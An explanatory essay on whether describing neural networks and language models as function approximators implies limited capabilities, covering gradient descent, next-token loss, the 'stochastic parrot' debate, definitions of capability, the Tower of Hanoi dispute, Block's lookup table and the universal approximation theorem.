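# Does Calling an AI Model a Function Approximator Show That Its Capabilities Are Limited?

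## The argument and the terms it uses

A neural network is a mathematical formula with many adjustable values, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights until the formula's outputs are close to the outputs in a set of examples. The examples usually come from a relationship that nobody can write down directly, such as the one between a photograph and the name of the animal in it. The trained network approximates that relationship, which is why engineers call it a function approximator. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are neural networks, so the term applies to them too.

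Many writers conclude from this that the models' abilities must be narrowly limited. They reason that if a language model is only a formula fitted to text, it can do little beyond repeating and recombining that text, however fluent it looks. Whether such a model is conscious is a separate question, and answering it would not settle which tasks the model can carry out.

### Fitting a line to three points

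A function is a rule that assigns exactly one output to each input. "Double the number" is a function, and so is the rule that assigns to each chess position the number of legal moves in it. Approximating a function means finding a formula whose outputs are close to the function's outputs.

The smallest useful example has a single weight, w. The formula y = w × x, a straight line through the origin with slope w, is fitted to the data points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 5). If the first guess is w = 1, the line gives 1, 2 and 3 where the data have 2, 4 and 5, so it misses by 1, 2 and 2. The loss is a number that measures how far the outputs are from the data. A common choice is the sum of the squared misses, here 1 + 4 + 4 = 9.

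Gradient descent, the standard method for lowering the loss, uses calculus to find how fast the loss changes as the weight changes. For this formula, the rate of change is −2 times the sum of x × (y − w × x) over the three points. At w = 1, that is −2 × (1 + 4 + 6) = −22. The rate is negative, so increasing w slightly lowers the loss. Gradient descent therefore raises w by a small fraction of 22. If the fraction is 0.025, w rises by 0.55 to 1.55.

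| x | y in the data | Line at slope 1 | Squared error | Line at slope 1.55 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.55 | 0.2025 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.10 | 0.8100 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4.65 | 0.1225 |
| Total | | | 9 | | 1.1350 |

One adjustment has cut the loss from 9 to about 1.1. Further steps bring the slope to about 1.79, where the loss reaches its minimum of about 0.36. The loss cannot reach zero because the three points do not lie on one line through the origin. Training then stops, and the weight stays fixed while people use the formula. For x = 4, which was not in the data, the line returns about 7.14. If that is close to the true value, the line has generalised, meaning that it performs correctly on an input outside its training data.

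The squared error has no further role once the slope is set. Zack Davis argues in *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* that the loss determines how the data affect the choice of line, but the finished line contains no representation of squared error.

A neural network replaces the single multiplication with many layers of multiplications. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear step, such as turning every negative number into zero. Training works as it did for the line, but with far more weights and data. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) lists 175 billion weights and 570 gigabytes of training data for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

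A formula with more weights than examples can match every example exactly and still produce nonsense on other inputs, which statisticians call overfitting. *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* reports that this happens in networks with slightly more weights than examples, but that generalisation improves again in much larger networks.

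### Predicting the next token

A language model's input is text, and its output is a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *The Long, Strange Journey of Language Models* (Warden, 2024) gives the example "Move it over", which a model might rate as likely to be followed by "to", "there" or "more". Nobody has to label the training examples by hand, because the text already contains the token that came next.

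The usual loss for this task is cross-entropy. At each position in the text, the loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. This is 0 bits for a probability of 1, 1 bit for one half, and 2 bits for one quarter. The loss for the whole dataset is the average over all positions.

Suppose that after the words "The coin came up" the training text continues with "heads" 70% of the time and "tails" 30% of the time. An uninformed model that gives each word 50% has a loss of 1 bit each time. A model that gives 70% and 30% has a loss of about 0.51 bits when the word is "heads" and about 1.74 bits when it is "tails". Its average loss is 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.74, or about 0.88 bits, which is the lowest possible for any pair of probabilities. An overconfident model that gives "heads" 90% and "tails" 10% has an average loss of about 1.10 bits,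 more than the uninformed model.

Training can remove only the gap of about 0.12 bits between the even guess and the best possible prediction. The other 0.88 bits remain because the four preceding words leave the outcome open. In general, cross-entropy equals the entropy of the data (the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor) plus a gap that shrinks to zero as the model's probabilities approach the true ones. The lowest possible loss depends on how much the earlier text reveals. If an earlier sentence mentions a coin with two heads, "heads" becomes nearly certain and the lowest possible loss falls close to zero.

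To write a paragraph, a program repeatedly picks one token from the list of probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that picking the token is a separate step with its own settings. The program can always take the most likely token, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The function the network computes therefore maps a text to a set of probabilities, and the sentences a user reads come from that function together with a rule for choosing tokens.

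Lin also describes the stages of building a chatbot. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then usually train the same weights further, on examples of instructions and good responses or on human ratings of the model's answers, in a stage called post-training. After that, the weights stay fixed while the model talks to people.

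### Autocomplete, curve fitting and the stochastic parrot

Most people encounter the argument as a slogan, and the slogans are older than the chatbots. Bender and colleagues trace the idea of a language model to the mathematician Claude Shannon in 1949 and the first working models to the early 1980s. Those models were parts of larger systems. A speech recogniser, for example, might produce several candidate sentences that sound alike, and the language model would pick the one whose words most plausibly follow each other. It used counts of short word sequences, usually looking back five words or fewer. Warden likens the task to autocomplete, and the comparison is largely fair for models of that kind.

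People kept using the word "autocomplete" when the models changed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, a guide for lay readers, cite reports of more than 100 million users within a few months. A blog post published soon afterwards, in 2023, was titled *GPT3 is Just Spicy Autocomplete*. Bergstrom and West make the same comparison for students in *Autocomplete in Overdrive*. They ask students to finish a sentence about a horse and a cow returning home, where the expected word is "barn", and then tell them that ChatGPT is basically doing the same thing.

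Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on reasoning with probabilities, did much to popularize the term "curve fitting". "All the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting," he said in a Quanta Magazine interview, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018). Pearl holds that a system that learns only associations, such as the one between fever and malaria, cannot answer questions about interventions ("What if we ban cigarettes?") or about what would have happened otherwise. He also said in the interview that he was "very impressed", because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems, though people who repeat the phrase tend to leave this out.

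Of the terms used in this argument, "stochastic parrot" has changed most from its original use. "Stochastic" means random, in the sense of following probabilities. Bender and colleagues coined the phrase in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?", which is mostly about the problems caused by size. They discuss the energy and money used in training, and datasets too large for anyone to document. They also warn that text from the internet over-represents dominant and sometimes abusive views, and that researchers were chasing test scores and neglecting other work. They introduce the parrot in one sentence of the sixth section, where they describe a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data, guided by probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". The passage explains why readers who find meaning in such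 text may be harmed.

So the claim about mechanism was one part of a wider critique of scale, data and social effects, as Lin also recounts. The abstract of *Unsafe AI for Education* (2025), an interview with Bender about the metaphor, also traces the phrase to a paper on harms. The phrase has become separated enough from that paper that El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026) credits the parrot metaphor to one study by Bender and the critique of bias and cost to another, although both come from the same paper. Salvaggio (2026), who closely reads the original passage, calls the analogy "increasingly contested" and notes that Bender and her co-author Margaret Mitchell both published new commentary on it that year.

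### The argument in full

A slogan leaves most of its reasoning unstated. Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The model is a function approximator.
2. Training chose its weights only to minimise loss on a dataset.
3. Those weights are now fixed.
4. Anything of which 1 to 3 hold can do little more than reproduce or blend its data.
5. Therefore the model's capabilities are limited.

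Few people defend the argument in exactly this form. Lisikh comes close in *The AI reasoning myth*, a newspaper opinion piece, arguing that because language models predict words, they have limits that no increase in scale can remove. The economist Brad DeLong, in *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, & Co*, describes language models as flexible interpolation functions that are too simple to be described with words like "reasoning". Bender told El País that the models only manipulate the form of language. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, write that human-like vocabulary hides important limitations of what they call "probabilistic automation systems". Tyler Austin Harper made a similar case in The Atlantic in 2025.

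Kelsey Piper's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, published in The Argument, is a rebuttal of Harper's article. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) rejects the argument that an LLM lacks cognition because it is "just a next-token predictor". *Against LLM Reductionism* grants that comparisons with autocomplete and look-up tables are partly true, but disputes the conclusions people draw from them. Lin rejects both the deflationary slogans and the opposite habit of treating the models as budding minds.

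The first three premises are accurate, with some qualification. The second describes a base model better than it describes a chatbot after post-training, and its use of "only" will need attention. But none of the three mentions ability. They are true of the line fitted to three points, which can only multiply a number by 1.79. They are equally true of GPT-3 as a base model, which even its critics in 2021 credited with tasks such as summarising and answering questions, though they added that it only appeared to handle meaning. Premises 1 to 3 therefore don't capture what separates the line from GPT-3. The conclusion depends on premise 4, which is stated without a reason.

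At least five different reasons could stand behind it:

- Being a function. Perhaps no rule that maps inputs to outputs can do certain things, whatever the rule is.
- The size of the network. A formula with a set number of weights and layers performs a set amount of arithmetic each time it runs, and some problems may need more.
- The objective. Training that rewards only good prediction may produce only the shallow habits that prediction requires.
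- The data. A model may have no way past what its examples contain, whether in skill or in subject matter.
- The fixed weights. A system that no longer changes may be unable to learn anything new.

These reasons call for different evidence, and they differ in how permanent the limit would be. A builder can enlarge a network that is too small, collect other data, change the objective or resume training, but none of these would help if being a function is itself the obstacle. The familiar versions of the argument also rely on different reasons. Pearl's complaint is mainly about the data, because he argues that associations do not contain the answers to causal questions. Lisikh holds that scaling cannot help, so his case cannot rest on the size of the network. When someone says "it's just autocomplete", it is often hard to tell which reason they mean, and a reply that answers one may not answer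 the others.

Every physical system is limited in some sense, so a reader learns little from the conclusion that a model's capabilities are limited until someone names something the model cannot do.

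## What it means to say that a system's capabilities are limited

Identifying what a model cannot do is hard, because a model that fails at a task with one prompt may succeed with another. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, gave language models a list of 50 names, followed by the question "What's the 25th name?" Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, answered correctly 21.33% of the time. When the prompt contained the list and question twice, it answered correctly 97.33% of the time. The model's weights were the same, and the second copy added no information.

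The order of the text explains the difference. In most language models, the computation at each token can use only the tokens before it. When the prompt appears once, the names come before the question, so the computation at the 25th name can't use the question. When the prompt is repeated, it can, because the names in the second copy come after the question in the first. Leviathan and colleagues also padded the single prompt with full stops to match the length of the repeated one, but this did not help.

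People would conclude that the model cannot find the 25th name in a list if they saw only the single prompt, but that it can if they saw only the doubled one.

### Capability and trying

Under recent definitions, one attempt is not enough to judge a capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed question as an observation that still needs a diagnosis, since the cause may be ambiguous wording or a fault in the scoring program. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires an average score across many questions and prompts that is well above a baseline and stays there when the wording changes slightly. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) measures capability as the probability that a model solves a task within a computing budget. A probability close to zero counts as practical impossibility, and one above a chosen threshold counts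 as reliable ability. Flash-Lite's 21% falls in the wide band between the two.

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, gives the most careful account. It adapts an old analysis of human ability, on which a person can do whatever they would do if they tried. In the adapted version, a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when it "tries" to. These conditions include the prompt, the rule for choosing tokens and any other software around the network.

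The word "reliably" excludes luck. A program that picks every token at random has some chance of producing any text, including a correct proof, but nobody would say it can prove theorems.

The condition about trying excludes outputs that are correct by coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to answer "57" to everything and then asks for 23 + 34. The output is correct, but the model has not added anything. Harding and Sharadin therefore count an output as an attempt at X only if the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at X, which does not require the model to have wishes or intentions. Their test is whether the output changes when the input changes in ways that matter for X, and stays the same when the input changes in ways that don't. If 24 replaces 23, a model that is adding will answer 58, while a model that is following the instruction will still answer 57. If "plus"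 replaces the plus sign, the adding model's answer should stay the same.

The same test works for the list of names. The answer should change if the question asks for the 24th name instead, but not if the question is merely reworded. If Flash-Lite passes this test on the doubled prompt, it has the capability, and the 21% measures how well the single prompt brings it out. The doubled prompt is fair because it does not reveal the answer.

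A high score also does not always show that a model has the capability being tested. Harding and Sharadin cite BERT, an earlier language model that did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. It relied largely on shortcuts, such as answering yes when the two sentences shared most of their words, and its scores fell on examples written so that these shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

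They acknowledge difficulties with their account. In translation, almost any change to the input changes the correct output, so there is little harmless variation to test with. Another difficulty arises if a model's post-training is so thorough that no prompt ever gets it to attempt hate speech. The model seems to have lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. A possible repair, they suggest, is to require that the model have some action practically available that would lead to the result.

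### Understanding and consciousness

A behavioural test cannot distinguish between two abilities that would produce the same outputs in every condition. Harding and Sharadin think that "genuine" understanding of language and sensitivity to which words occur together may be two such abilities.

If a lack of understanding affects what a model does, it will show on some task, and the claim that the model lacks understanding is also a claim about capability. If it does not affect what the model does, it may matter a great deal to philosophy, but it does not limit the model's capabilities. Bender's view that language models manipulate only the form of language is a claim about understanding. It implies a limit on what they can do only if we add the premise that some task requires more than form.

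Consciousness is a separate question again, as Gilestro notes in *The Mimicry Trap*.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists have long had to judge what infants and animals know from behaviour that may not show it. They distinguish competence (the underlying capacity) from performance (what the subject does on a particular occasion). Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that comparisons between people and machines need the same distinction.

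In one of his examples, some networks trained to label photographs confidently label a meaningless pattern of grey bars "crossword puzzle". They seem to process images quite differently from people, but at least part of the apparent difference arises because the networks have to choose from a fixed list of labels that doesn't include "grey bars". When Zhou and Firestone restricted people to the same kind of choice, people picked the network's label more often than chance would predict.

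Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe three ways in which a language model can fail despite being competent:

- The test may demand something extra. Asking a model which of two sentences is better English often gives worse results than checking which one it assigns the higher probability.
- The model may have too little computation available, like a student who fails a problem in their head and solves it with pen and paper.
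- One mechanism may interfere with another. Small networks that had already formed a general method for a kind of addition kept making errors on new sums until further training removed the answers they had memorised.

A defender could use this distinction to excuse any failure. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, note that many cognitive scientists doubt that competence and performance are so sharply separated even in people, and that an appeal to performance limits needs its own evidence. For the list of names, the padded prompt and the known order of computation provide that evidence. The distinction also counts against models. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that GPT-4 did much worse on programming-contest problems missing from its training data than its reported scores suggested.

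### Three meanings of "cannot"

People use "cannot" for three claims of very different strength.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| No network of this kind could do X | A proof that holds for every possible setting of the weights |
| This trained network cannot do X | A thorough search for conditions that bring X out |
| This network cannot do X in this set-up | A test in that set-up, with enough trials |

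Researchers have proved limits on whole families of networks, for example that transformers, the usual design for language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass. Failing to train a network to do something does not prove that networks of its kind cannot do it, as the history of one simple visual task illustrates.

In 2018 Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine convolutional networks, a design widely used for images, to say whether two shapes were the same or different. All nine scored at or near chance. On one version of the task, the best network was still not clearly above chance after a million examples, whereas people need about six. The researchers described a "fundamental inability" to learn visual relations efficiently and robustly. Firestone considered the superficial explanations for the difference between the networks and people, found that none fitted, and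 judged the difference to be deep.

In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) took designs from the 2018 study and changed only the training method. Ordinary training looks for one set of weights that does well on all the examples. Their method, meta-learning, looks for starting weights from which a little further training gives good results on any one type of shape. With ordinary training, the networks mostly did no better than chance. With meta-learning on the same images, the largest network was almost perfect. It also scored about 95% on most types of shape that the researchers had left out of its training, and lower on three.

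So weights that could do the task had existed all along, but ordinary training had not found them. A narrower claim about the amount of training data still holds, because the successful training used roughly 100,000 images, far more than six. The people in the comparison, however, had a lifetime of visual experience.

When a claim of limited capability concerns one trained network, the question is whether the network lacks an ability or the ability is only hard to bring out. No search covers every prompt, so the claim becomes stronger gradually, as more serious attempts to bring out the ability fail. Harding and Sharadin add that a small amount of further training can serve as a test. If very little training produces the ability, the original network probably had it already.

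A test is enough to check a claim about one set-up, but the number of trials matters. If a model fails all ten trials, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, since a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. After 300 straight failures, the true rate could, by the same standard, still be as high as about 1%.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A widely reported argument in 2025 conflated these claims. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 moves and 15 need 32,767. The models' accuracy fell to zero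 beyond a certain puzzle size, and some critics took this as proof that such models cannot reason.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) asked several models to write a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, rather than list every move. The models nearly always wrote a correct program, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. This is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the solution is famous and writing it down is a different task from carrying it out.

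In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) ran a better test of whether the length of the answer was the obstacle. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still failed at around eight disks, so that model's weakness was partly real.

Small error rates explain much of such a collapse. A solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time completes 255 moves without a mistake about 77% of the time and 1,023 moves about 36% of the time. Its chance of completing a million is effectively zero. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a puzzle of more than a million moves without an error by giving each move to a separate run of a model and choosing among several answers to each step by vote. No single model did this alone, but the result shows that a system built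 from language models can carry out a procedure that long.

### Trivial and substantive limits

The Apple tests also included a river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs with a three-person boat, yet the researchers counted these cases as failures by the models. The researchers replied to critics that performance had mostly collapsed starting at three pairs, when the puzzle can still be solved. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 100 pairs with a four-person boat but struggled with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

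Being unable to solve an impossible puzzle is a trivial limit, because every solver shares it. The limits of memory, time and accuracy that come with being finite are trivial for the same reason. People lose track of sentences with several nested clauses, and linguists usually attribute this to limited working memory rather than ignorance of grammar. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) questions the practice of excusing such errors in people while counting them against models.

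A substantive limit is one that applies to networks but not to people in comparable conditions. Making the conditions comparable can reverse a result. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

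### What a useful claim contains

Gilestro asks anyone who denies that a machine has some ability to specify a test in advance, one that can be run and that would count as showing the ability if a person passed it. A claim that a system is limited should go a little further and name a task, a bound on resources (such as time, length of text, tools or number of attempts) and a reason the task is out of reach within that bound. The reason matters because it indicates which changes would remove the limit.

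The list of names is a modest example of a limit. Flash-Lite cannot reliably pick out the 25th of 50 names when it sees the list once and answers immediately, because the names come before the question. This claim is specific enough to test, and it suggests a remedy. "It's just autocomplete" suggests a reason for a limit but doesn't specify which task is limited or by how much.

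## Whether being a function limits a system

People who say a language model is "just autocomplete" may mean that it is only a function, and that this alone limits what it can do. This is the easiest of the possible reasons for a limit to test, because "function" has an exact meaning and describes almost anything that acts, including people.

### What counts as a function

A ticket machine that charges three coins has a state, which is the number of coins already in it. The state and the new coin together determine the output and the next state. The output is therefore a function of those two things, even though the same input has different outputs, with the first two coins producing nothing and the third producing a ticket. Alternatively, we can leave out the state and count the whole history of coins as the input, since a third coin after two others always produces a ticket.

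Chance does not change this. If a machine gives a prize one time in ten, the function maps each history to the probability of a prize, just as a language model maps each text to probabilities.

A brain fits the description too. What a person does next depends on what reaches the senses, the present state of the brain and perhaps chance. That state came from an earlier one and everything that has happened to the person since. If we take the brain at birth as the starting point and a lifetime of events as the input, the probabilities of the person's next actions are a function of that input. It is still a function even though nobody could write it down and no two people ever receive the same input. Anyone who denies that a brain fits would have to hold that behaviour depends on something besides the body, what happens to it and chance.

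People can also be described as functions, so if being a function ruled out proving theorems or holding conversations, people couldn't do those things either. The category "function" is therefore too broad to explain a limit, though this doesn't show that the function inside a language model resembles a person's.

### One function, several procedures

In mathematics, a function is just its pairs of inputs and outputs. Addition pairs the inputs 47 and 38 with the output 85, but it doesn't specify how to get 85. A child might start at 47 and count up 38 times. An adult with a pencil would add 7 and 8 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add 4, 3 and 1 to get 8. Someone else might look up the answer in a printed table.

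The three methods give the same answers but need vastly different amounts of time and storage. For two 20-digit numbers, the pencil method takes 20 small additions. Counting up at a billion steps a second would take hundreds or thousands of years, and the table would need about 10⁴⁰ entries (a 1 followed by 40 zeros).

The neuroscientist David Marr made this distinction central to the study of vision. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision* (1982), he illustrates it with a supermarket cash register. The most abstract level of explanation covers what the device computes and why. The register adds prices because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill, for example that buying nothing costs nothing. The rules of addition hold however the register represents numbers and carries out the sum. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a page of course notes from the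 University of Edinburgh, describes the two lower levels. The procedure is to add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum exceeds nine, and the hardware consists of wires and transistors.

Marr also points out that how a system represents information affects what it can easily do. Decimal notation makes it easy to recognize a power of ten, such as 1,000, but hard to recognize a power of two, and binary notation does the reverse. Roman numerals make multiplication awkward.

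"Function approximator" describes a system at Marr's most abstract level, and only vaguely, because it does not name the function. The same is true of "next-token predictor". *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that such a phrase describes the task a model solves but not the kind of algorithm that solves it. What a system can do in an hour or with a given amount of memory depends on its algorithm.

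### Block's lookup table

The least impressive way to compute a function is to store every answer in advance. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block asks whether a machine that held a conversation this way would be intelligent.

Block imagines programmers who list every conversation someone could type in an hour with one side always replying sensibly. The list is finite because English has a finite number of words and people can type only so much in an hour. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would.

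The machine replies only by searching its list of conversations. When someone types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the person answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

Block concludes that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" because a programmer thought of every clever remark it makes. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but this isn't evidence that he is a brilliant player. Block infers that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. A reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects this inference and argues that the machine's lack of intelligence lies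 in its linguistic behaviour, not in its internal processes.

Block's argument, however, does not support the sceptic's claim about capability. It requires a machine that can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types, and Block says that his machine can. He then extends the idea beyond conversation. Human senses have limited resolution, so a finite list could also cover everything a person might see or hear in a given time. A robot that used such a list would have every behavioural capacity that people have. So even if someone proved that a language model was a lookup table, Block's example would give them grounds to call it unintelligent, but would not identify any task that the model must fail.

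No real network could be a table of this kind, though. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible prompts that are exactly 100 tokens long. The table would need an entry for each one, but GPT-3 has fewer than 10¹² weights, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, the table would still need 10¹⁰⁰ entries. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar calculation for 100-word conversations with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and gets 10⁴⁰⁰ entries.

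Block anticipates this objection. He estimates that his machine would need to store about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, and replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. Logical possibility is enough for an argument about the concept of intelligence, but it doesn't show that an existing network works by lookup.

A network could still store some of its answers. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which networks memorised random labels for millions of examples, with no rule to learn. They also think GPT-4 may produce some of its answers by more or less reproducing its training text.

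But a partial table has no entry for a new prompt. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 cannot supply 13 × 12, as *Representation in large language models* notes. Most long prompts are new. DeLong puts the chance that anyone has written a given string of 20 words before at less than 0.1%, unless it is a quotation, a cliché or boilerplate. To answer a new prompt, a network needs some procedure that produces an answer it has not stored. The procedure may or may not be a good one, and researchers can investigate that by looking inside the network.

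### The universal approximation theorem

Mathematicians have also asked whether there are functions that no neural network can come close to. The best-known answer is the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko proved in one form in 1989. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White also proved a version. It concerns networks with a single layer of units between input and output. Each unit multiplies the inputs by weights, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function, σ. The network's output is a weighted sum of the results:

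g(x) = c₁σ(a₁·x + b₁) + … + cₖσ(aₖ·x + bₖ)

Here x is the list of inputs, k is the number of units, and the a's, b's and c's are the adjustable weights. Cybenko's version covers S-shaped choices of σ, as the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains. A later version, which Landgrebe and Smith (2026) quote in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, covers every continuous σ that is not a polynomial:

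For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region K, and any ε > 0, a network with enough units and suitable weights has an output g(x) that differs from f(x) by less than ε at every point x in K.

The target and the margin are fixed first, and the number of units depends on both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that no single number of units works for every target.

The theorem also applies to text, although text is made of separate tokens. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so we can represent each one as a separate point, and some continuous function passes through whatever outputs we choose for those points. So for any assignment of next-token probabilities to the 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts, including one that would reproduce the replies of Block's machine, some network comes as close as we like. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses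 a version of the theorem to show that networks are not specialised tools in the way that linear regression is specialised for linear relationships.

A small example shows what the theorem leaves out. Let r(z) be the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers alone. The following network has five units and approximates x² between 0 and 1:

g(x) = 0.2r(x) + 0.4r(x − 0.2) + 0.4r(x − 0.4) + 0.4r(x − 0.6) + 0.4r(x − 0.8)

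Its graph is five connected straight segments that meet the curve at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Between those points, its error is at most 0.01.

These weights come from working backwards from the formula x². The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them from examples or that the network will be small. With one input, reducing the largest error to 0.0001 takes only 50 segments of equal width instead of five. But the same approach with 100 inputs, each divided into five intervals, would produce about 10⁷⁰ cells. Better constructions exist for many functions, and how large a network a given function needs is the subject of a separate branch of the theory.

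The theorem also doesn't guarantee a good approximation outside the region K. This network returns 4.6 at x = 3, where x² is 9, and 0 at x = −1, where x² is 1.

The theorem does not mention data, and the absence of a guarantee outside K does not prove that a network is wrong there. So the restriction to K, which *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) takes as the theorem's main lesson, does not support the paper's conclusion that a network knows nothing beyond its data. A line y = w × x fitted to examples of the rule "double the number" is right even a million units from the nearest example, because the formula has the same form as the rule. Whether a trained network is right far from its examples depends on the procedure it has learned, and people have to find out by testing it.

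The universal approximation theorem removes one supposed obstacle to AI, but it doesn't give enthusiasts a reason to expect success. Polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and nobody takes that as evidence that they will lead to capable AI systems.

Even Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, grant that representational capacity "is not the bottleneck". They object that human behaviour comes from a system that keeps changing, so there may be no stable function to approximate, and past data may not represent the future. Their example is a repeated gamble that multiplies a person's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round, but a single gambler who keeps playing can expect to lose about 5% a round in the long run. The group average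 is therefore a poor guide to any one person's history.

Their argument shows that good results on training data don't guarantee good results once the source of the data changes. Showing that a machine must fail in those conditions would take a further argument. They claim that nobody can obtain the right equations and starting conditions for a complex system, not that its behaviour would be uncomputable if someone had them. So their argument is about what people can model or learn from data, not about what functions can do.

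### The redescription fallacy

Millière and Buckner call a common pattern in these debates the redescription fallacy. Someone notices that a model's operations are also statistical calculations, linear algebra or next-token predictions, and concludes that the model cannot have some cognitive capacity. Millière and Buckner reply that the same reasoning would imply that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, or that a brain cannot think because it is a collection of neurons firing.

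Such an argument becomes valid if we add the premise that nothing of the kind described could have the capacity. This premise needs evidence, and sometimes a detail in the description provides it by ruling out the capacity. For example, a piano cannot make a held note swell, because the string only loses energy after the hammer strikes it. Similarly, the formula y = w × x cannot return 5 when x is 0, whatever the value of w.

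A description that specifies details such as a network's number of layers can support a proof that the network cannot perform some task in a single pass. The term "function approximator" includes no such detail, since it also covers networks that closely approximate any continuous function on a bounded region.

Millière and Buckner are writing about cognition, but arguments about which tasks a model can do have the same gap. They add that a model's architecture, size, training objective and data often do not settle what the trained model can do, so researchers also need experiments on its behaviour and internal workings. They suggest a null hypothesis that the model is merely a lookup table, to be held until evidence refutes it, which is a fair starting point for a sceptic. Pointing out the fallacy does not show that a model has the disputed ability.

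### What the plain descriptions are good for

DeLong has a practical reason for calling language models flexible interpolation functions. He thinks picturing them as brains makes it harder to see why they behave as they do. For example, he asked ChatGPT for the archive.org address of a scanned copy of a particular 2008 edition of Machiavelli's *The Prince*, and it did not give him the correct one. Interpolation explains this kind of error well. A model trained on many such addresses can produce one with the right form, but the details are largely arbitrary, so it can't infer them from similar addresses. A user who pictures the model as a librarian would expect it to give the right address or say it didn't know.

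A few days later, DeLong argued in *Another Brief Note on the Flexible-Function View of MAMLMs* that this kind of system probably has limits. In his account, the model finds word sequences close to the prompt and averages their continuations. More resources would make the interpolation finer, but he doubts the gains would continue indefinitely.

DeLong's account runs into trouble over what "close" means. For the question "What is 4,817 + 2,596?", the texts closest in wording contain other sums with other answers, and averaging those answers is not a way to calculate 7,413. If "close" means similar in wording, the account implies that models will fail on new sums, so it doesn't describe any model that reliably gets them right. If it means having the same answer, the model has to work out the sum before it can tell which texts are close, and the account no longer implies a limit on what the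 model can do.

Millière and Buckner raise the possibility that models interpolate between vectors, the lists of numbers that a network learns to assign to words and passages. Which words or passages count as close would then depend on what the network has learned to represent. They suggest that interpolating in this way may be what lets models generalise flexibly. DeLong's description is therefore useful for anticipating errors, but it doesn't establish a limit on what a model can do until someone specifies what the model interpolates between.

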